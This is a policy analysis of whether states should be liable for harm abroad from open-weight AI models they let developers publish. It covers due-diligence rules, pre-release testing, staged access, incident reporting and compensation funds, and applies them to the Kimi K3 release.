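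Without liability, State A compares its benefit of 40 with its harm of 5 and approves the release. With full liability, it bears the whole harm, compares 40 with 60, and refuses. The world then loses a net gain of 40. State A cannot solve this by charging the foreigners who benefit, because the developer gives the model away instead of charging for access, as a closed service could.

Posner and Sykes describe the same problem in the case of a military intervention to stop a genocide. The intervening country already bears the costs, while others get most of the benefits. If it also had to pay for its soldiers' violations, it might decide not to intervene.

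A due-diligence rule can avoid this outcome. Suppose reasonable precautions cost State A 3 and reduce the expected harm from 60 to 45, of which 4 falls at home and 41 abroad. Under this rule, State A pays for foreign harm only if it skips the precautions, and then only for the 14 they would have prevented.

| Rule | What State A does | State A's net gain | The world's net gain | Foreign harm left unpaid |
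|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Approves without precautions | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Full liability | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Due diligence | Approves with precautions | 33 | 52 | 41 |

Without liability, State A skips the precautions because they cost 3 and save it only 1. Under full liability, it refuses approval even with precautions because it would still lose 8. Under due diligence, it takes the precautions and approves because skipping them would cut its gain from 33 to 21.

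This result assumes that injured states can prove their claims. If they recovered only a tenth of what a careless State A owed, it would expect to pay 1.4, and skipping the precautions would be slightly cheaper than taking them. The rule works only if they recover more than a seventh. For a similar problem, Posner and Sykes suggest doubling the damages if victims can trace the harm only half the time. An international court would be unlikely to do this, so the difficulty of proving causation weakens the incentive to take precautions as well as the victims' claims.

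Due diligence can also fail with a more dangerous model. Suppose the benefits are the same but the expected harm is 200, and precautions reduce it to 150, of which 15 falls in State A. If State A only had to take precautions, it would still approve the release, because it would gain 22 even though the world as a whole would lose 53. The duty must therefore include refusing a release when the remaining danger to everyone outweighs the benefits. Officials would have to estimate both, and they couldn't do so as precisely as this example does.

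Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, offers a way to choose between the rules. He observes that American law generally uses negligence, which requires a lack of care, where an activity's harms and benefits to outsiders roughly balance, and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits. In the first example, foreigners receive benefits of 60 and face harm of 55, so negligence fits. In the second, they face far more harm than benefit, so strict liability fits. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would apply the American rule for ultrahazardous activities, a form of strict liability, to advanced AI in general. That seems too broad for open models, many of which are harmless, but reasonable for a release as dangerous as the one in the second example.

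In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence also depends on whether the parties expose each other to similar risks. The United States and China both have companies that publish powerful models. Most countries have none, so they bear the risk without imposing a similar one. They therefore have a better claim to compensation without proof of fault than the United States and China have against each other.

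Even when due diligence works as intended, it leaves foreign victims with a loss of 41. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that negligence rules in general have this problem, because a perfectly applied rule still lets people impose "reasonable" risks on others without compensating them, which encourages too much risky activity. Foreigners as a group gain in the example, with benefits of 60, but the hospital that loses its computers may not be among those who benefited.

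State A could pay part of that loss and still have reason to approve the release. If it took every precaution and paid half the remaining foreign harm, or 20.5, it would keep a gain of 12.5. It would approve the release as long as its share stayed below about 80%. The countries that benefit could cover the other half and still gain as a group, although each would prefer that the others paid.

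## The obligations a home state would take on

A state that accepted responsibility for open-weight releases would have to do most of its work before a developer published anything. Nearly all the duties it would need already exist in some form for other private activities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* is sceptical of adapting existing rules, because AI's "nearly free proliferation" does not fit templates made for other dangerous technologies. That is a good reason to leave out duties that depend on controlling a model after release, such as recall, but a weaker objection to testing before release or to compensation, since a state can pay for damage without controlling the model that caused it.

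| Stage | Duty | Closest existing regime | Who could check it | Does existing law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Know which models are coming | Cross-border pollution | A treaty registry | Arguably |
| | Set a capability threshold | Export control | Other governments | No |
| | Test with safeguards removed | Cross-border pollution | A second country's testers | Arguably, though not this method |
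| | Authorise or refuse | Pollution, seabed mining | The registry | Arguably |
| | Warn other states | Pollution | The states warned | Arguably |
| At release | Stage the access | Precaution in environmental law | Hosting sites | No |
| | Record the model's identity | Registration of space objects | Anyone with the files | No |
| | Name a responsible company | Nuclear power | The registry | No |
| After release | Report incidents | EU and Californian release rules | Victims and security firms | Not generally |
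| | Act on hosted copies | Cyber operations | The injured state | In some states, after a warning |
| | Help investigators | Cyber operations | The injured state | Disputed |
| Compensation | Require insurance | Nuclear power, space launches | Insurers | No |
| | Open the courts | Seabed mining | Victims | Not clearly |
| | Set up a fund | Seabed mining, nuclear power | Auditors | No |

"Arguably" in the table means that the answer depends on whether the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm covers software. If it does, State A already had to look out for dangerous models, assess them, require permission and warn others. The duties concerning hosted copies and investigations have a firmer basis in states that accept that the territorial duty applies to cyberattacks, but they begin only once the state knows of specific misuse.

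State A could put most of the list into national law without waiting for a treaty. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, makes the same point about testing and other precautions. But if State A failed to enforce its own law, State B would have a claim only if that failure also breached an international obligation.

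### Finding the models that need a test

State A could learn what its developers are planning by requiring regular reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report confidentially every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and report material changes within four business days. The same reports could cover planned training runs and releases at little cost, since few companies train models of this size.

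The timing of reports would need to be stricter for open weights. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on Thursday 23 July. A developer with four business days to report the assessment could have waited until Wednesday 29 July, two days after Moonshot published the weights. State A should therefore forbid developers from publishing weights until they have reported, rather than rely on a deadline alone.

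Filings can also reach the wrong officials. Boulanin and colleagues write that economy or industry ministries typically lead on responsible AI development while cybersecurity authorities handle the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, and that the two may share little information. One authority should both receive the filings and have the power to stop a release.

That authority needs a rule for choosing which models to test. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers training compute a workable proxy but wants definitions based on capability. Compute has the advantage that developers know the figure before training. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of a fictional company, Unicorn AI, whose next training run would use four times the legal threshold, so the law would apply before the model existed.

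Compute and size are much weaker indicators of what a finished model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is the same size as K3 but far better at hacking. State A should use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what the developer may publish.

For hacking, the capability threshold could be one complete attack on the simulated company network in ten attempts. K3 reached that level in July. The threshold should be lower than the level of danger State A is prepared to accept, because others can further train a published model. But a low threshold would also hold back some models that defenders could use.

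The threshold also has to be the same in every home state. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues contrast Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been much less dangerous, but no common rule required anyone to check. A government that set its own threshold would be tempted to raise it whenever a national champion came close to it.

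Voluntary guidance does not fill this gap. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, published due diligence guidance for AI companies in February that leaves each company to identify its own priority risks. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, trade unions and OECD Watch, a civil society network, criticised the guidance for not naming any specific risks. It helps State B a little by describing what a careful company does, but an official could not use it to decide whether to stop a release.

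### Testing, deciding and warning

State A's testers should use a version of the model with its refusals removed. Boulanin and colleagues want companies to let vetted outsiders test models that have no safety restrictions, and State A would have to require this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI, one of the two bodies that tested K3, the main US government institution for frontier AI safety. Such a body could do the testing if it had the legal power to demand access to a model before release.

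The developer should also have to justify the release. Özcan and colleagues recommend the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and backs them with evidence. Gaps in the evidence count against the release, so the developer has a reason to look for problems.

Running the tests is cheap. K3's ten attempts on the simulated network could use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Staff would cost far more. Forty specialists at $250,000 each would cost State A $10 million a year, or 5% of the loss from one hospital attack. Testing can also be quick. The British and American testers published their preliminary results a week after Moonshot announced K3.

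The greater danger is that the tests miss some of a model's abilities, either because the developer hides them or because the testers do not know how to bring them out. A second country's testers could repeat the most important tests, which would also make it harder for State A to favour its own companies.

After the tests, State A has to authorise the release, refuse it or attach conditions. Governments already intervene informally. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily in June 2026, the month it also restricted Anthropic's models. An informal request is quick, but it may leave no written reasons that the company can appeal against or State B can examine later. A written decision within 30 days would be better. It would delay the release by up to a month,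 but the developer would lose less if it could sell hosted access in the meantime.

State A could make approval conditional on safeguards built into the weights, but these safeguards should not justify approving an otherwise unacceptable model. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, and on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Özcan and colleagues regard these methods as promising but early, and it is uncertain whether unlearning survives determined retraining.

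State A should warn other governments when the tests are finished, rather than when the developer releases the weights. Most hospitals need more than four days to fix their systems. The warning should say what kinds of network the model can attack and when the developer hopes to release it.

A detailed warning could help criminals choose a model and a target. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with intelligence agencies on classified findings and turn them into guidance that other countries can use but that doesn't reveal the weaknesses. That would work between allies, but State A might tell a rival much less, and the rival might not believe what it was told.

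### Publishing in stages

Özcan and colleagues would keep open access for most models. For a model above the safety threshold but with clear scientific value, they propose letting only credentialed researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' data. Other researchers could use a "sandbox", where they work with the model but never receive its weights. They would keep a model unreleased if there is no safe way to release it.

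The OECD likewise advises companies to widen access gradually as evidence about the risks emerges. K3 is a small example of why this helps, since outsiders tested it during the eleven days when it was available only as a hosted service.

Controlled downloads are riskier than the comparison with medical data suggests, because one leak has the same effect as publication. If 1,000 research groups each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Downloads should therefore be limited to a few groups, and everyone else should use the sandbox. Both options require staff and computers, and a developer that gives its model away may be reluctant to pay for them.

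When the developer publishes a model, the registry should keep its digital fingerprint and a complete copy, so investigators can compare altered versions with the original. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The record would be of little use if someone trained a new model on K3's answers.

The developer also has to name a company that will accept claims. The developer could not avoid this by calling the model a mere component, at least under the OECD's view that distributing open-source software is a way of deploying an AI system. The obvious way to evade the rule is to name a subsidiary with no money, so State A should require a guarantee from the parent company.

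### What remains to be done after release

A developer cannot report attacks it does not see, so State A would need reports from hospitals, security firms and the companies that host models, including foreign ones. It could use the OECD's definitions for these reports. An AI "incident" includes cases where using an AI system leads directly or indirectly to "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure". A "hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

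Both definitions would help State B. The hospital attack is clearly an incident, and the public evaluation four days before the release arguably revealed a hazard. If State A also had to pass on reports of hazards, its duty would begin before anyone was hurt.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty has key limitations and that serious incidents could go unreported under a narrow reading. It also notes that the Act allows, but does not require, EU regulators to share information with their American counterparts. That is not enough for State B, which needs the reports even when regulators find it inconvenient to share them.

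State A has little power over copies. It can make the developer withdraw its official files and order sites on its own territory to remove versions altered for attacks. When the files are on a foreign site, as K3's are, State A can only ask the host state to act. Officials may also remove harmless versions by mistake, so their publishers need a quick way to appeal.

To help State B's investigators, State A would need a contact point that answers at all hours and some staff time. The developer would have to hand over its test records and help identify the model. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), a research plan from the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), lists gaps in national law enforcement and problems of jurisdiction among the subjects to be studied. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study from the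 same institute, examines why policy has not kept pace as open models spread to malicious groups.

A home state with a duty to collect evidence would have a conflict of interest, because the evidence might be used against it. A treaty could let a court draw conclusions from a state's refusal to cooperate, much as the International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence in the Corfu Channel case.

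### Paying for the remaining harm

Insurance and a fund would have to cover the harms that prevention misses. If State A's developers made ten covered releases a year and paid $2 million into the fund for each, it would take ten years to collect the $200 million needed to cover a single hospital attack. State A would therefore need to guarantee the fund in its early years, and independent auditors would have to make sure that the state did not spend the money on something else.

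Opening courts to foreign victims would cost less but expose developers to more claims. State A would have to let foreign victims sue on the same terms as its own citizens, and stop its courts from declining to hear their cases because another country would be a more convenient place for the trial. The duty would achieve little if the developer had no assets, so it should be paired with compulsory insurance.

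Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies already run National Contact Points, which handle complaints about companies outside the courts. If State A were the United States or France, the hospitals could complain to its National Contact Point about the developer. The office could not order compensation, and China does not take part.

### Universities and volunteers

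*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare universities much paperwork, and it makes sense where only large companies can build the most dangerous models. With open weights, however, a small team can start from a model that someone else spent heavily to train. If such a team made K3 better at hacking and published the result, a rule for large developers would not apply to them.

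Small developers should therefore be exempt unless they publish a model that reaches the capability threshold or an altered version of such a model. The OECD similarly scales the due diligence it expects of companies to their size, but also to the severity of the harm. Özcan and colleagues add that research collectives such as EleutherAI, which has published its own models, typically lack formal procedures for release decisions.

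State A should test these groups' models for free, using the public facilities that Boulanin and colleagues want governments to build partly for researchers and small firms. It could also pay the groups' insurance premiums if it thought a release was in the public interest. A volunteer group that could not get approval could still offer its model through a sandbox.

A model's volunteer developers may live in a dozen countries and have no company. The practical solution is for hosting sites to refuse a covered model unless a person or organisation takes responsibility for it. That party's state would then count as the home state. A group could still share the files directly between its members' computers, but far fewer people would find them.

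### Models developed in several countries

Suppose a company based in State A trains a model on rented computers in State E and publishes it through a subsidiary in State F. State A should remain responsible because the company makes its decisions there. State F should also be responsible, as a second sponsor would be under the seabed rules. Otherwise, it could earn fees from releases it never examined. State B could then claim the whole loss from either state, as under the space rules for joint launches.

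State E should have a smaller duty because it may never see the finished model, though it can require its data centres to report very large training runs to State A. For example, if the American allegations about K3 are true and Moonshot did use restricted chips in Thailand, the Thai government might have discovered that a Chinese company was renting a lot of computing power, but it could hardly have known how well K3 would attack a network.

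Ownership can be hard to trace, so a company might hide its connection to the subsidiary. The registry could ask who paid for the training and who received the income from the hosted service. A developer that answers falsely should lose its insurance cover and its right to publish, but victims should still receive their compensation.

A model can also become dangerous after it crosses a border. If a company in another country retrains State A's model and publishes a stronger version, that country should test the new version as a separate release. State A would still have to show that it had accounted for such improvements when it approved the original.

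### States that cannot test

Many governments lack the staff and equipment to assess AI risks, according to Boulanin and colleagues. They suggest that a body such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could help countries pool testing resources. National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024, but a year later it was still at an early stage.

A home state without testers should still have to ensure that a model is tested, but it should be able to rely on another country's results. The assessment of K3 shows that this is feasible, because neither country that tested it was its home state. But a home state may not trust foreign results. The White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model the day before an American agency published its test results, so Beijing had some reason to doubt the agency's neutrality even if the tests were sound.

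The home state could reduce this problem by choosing two testers from a list in the treaty, at least one from a country with no leading developer. If the testers disagreed, the home state would have to explain in writing which result it accepted. It would also remain responsible for its decision. Otherwise, poor countries could become convenient places to publish models.

### Kimi K3 against the list

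Some of these steps did happen before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

| Duty | What happened with K3 | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Know the model is coming | Public announcement and release date eleven days ahead | Moonshot |
| Set a capability threshold | No known Chinese threshold for publishing weights | Nobody |
| Test with safeguards removed | Preliminary tests of the hosted model, with K3's safeguards on | UK and US agencies |
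| Authorise or refuse | No public decision | Nobody |
| Warn other states | Public assessment four days ahead | UK and US agencies |
| Stage the access | Hosted service for eleven days, then open to everyone | Moonshot |
| Record the model's identity | Official copy on Hugging Face, but no treaty registry | Moonshot |
| Name a responsible company | Known publisher, but no rule directing claims to it | Moonshot |
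| Report incidents, act on copies, help investigators | No attack traced to K3 so far | Not yet tested |
| Insurance and a fund | No known scheme for foreign victims | Nobody |
| Open the courts | No special route for foreign victims | Nobody |

On the public record, China took none of these steps. Its officials may have examined K3 privately, and evidence that they did would help China answer a claim of carelessness. But the steps that others took do not replace action by China. The British and American agencies could test the model and publish a warning, and Moonshot could choose to delay releasing the weights, but only China could order it to do so.

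The situation had improved somewhat by the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November. Moonshot had measured the model's hacking ability and reduced it a little, and China's new registration rule arguably required the company to report the release. But China's draft would approve such releases almost automatically. Officials would learn that a dangerous model was coming, but they would not have to test it or decide whether to stop it, so State B's hospitals would be no safer.
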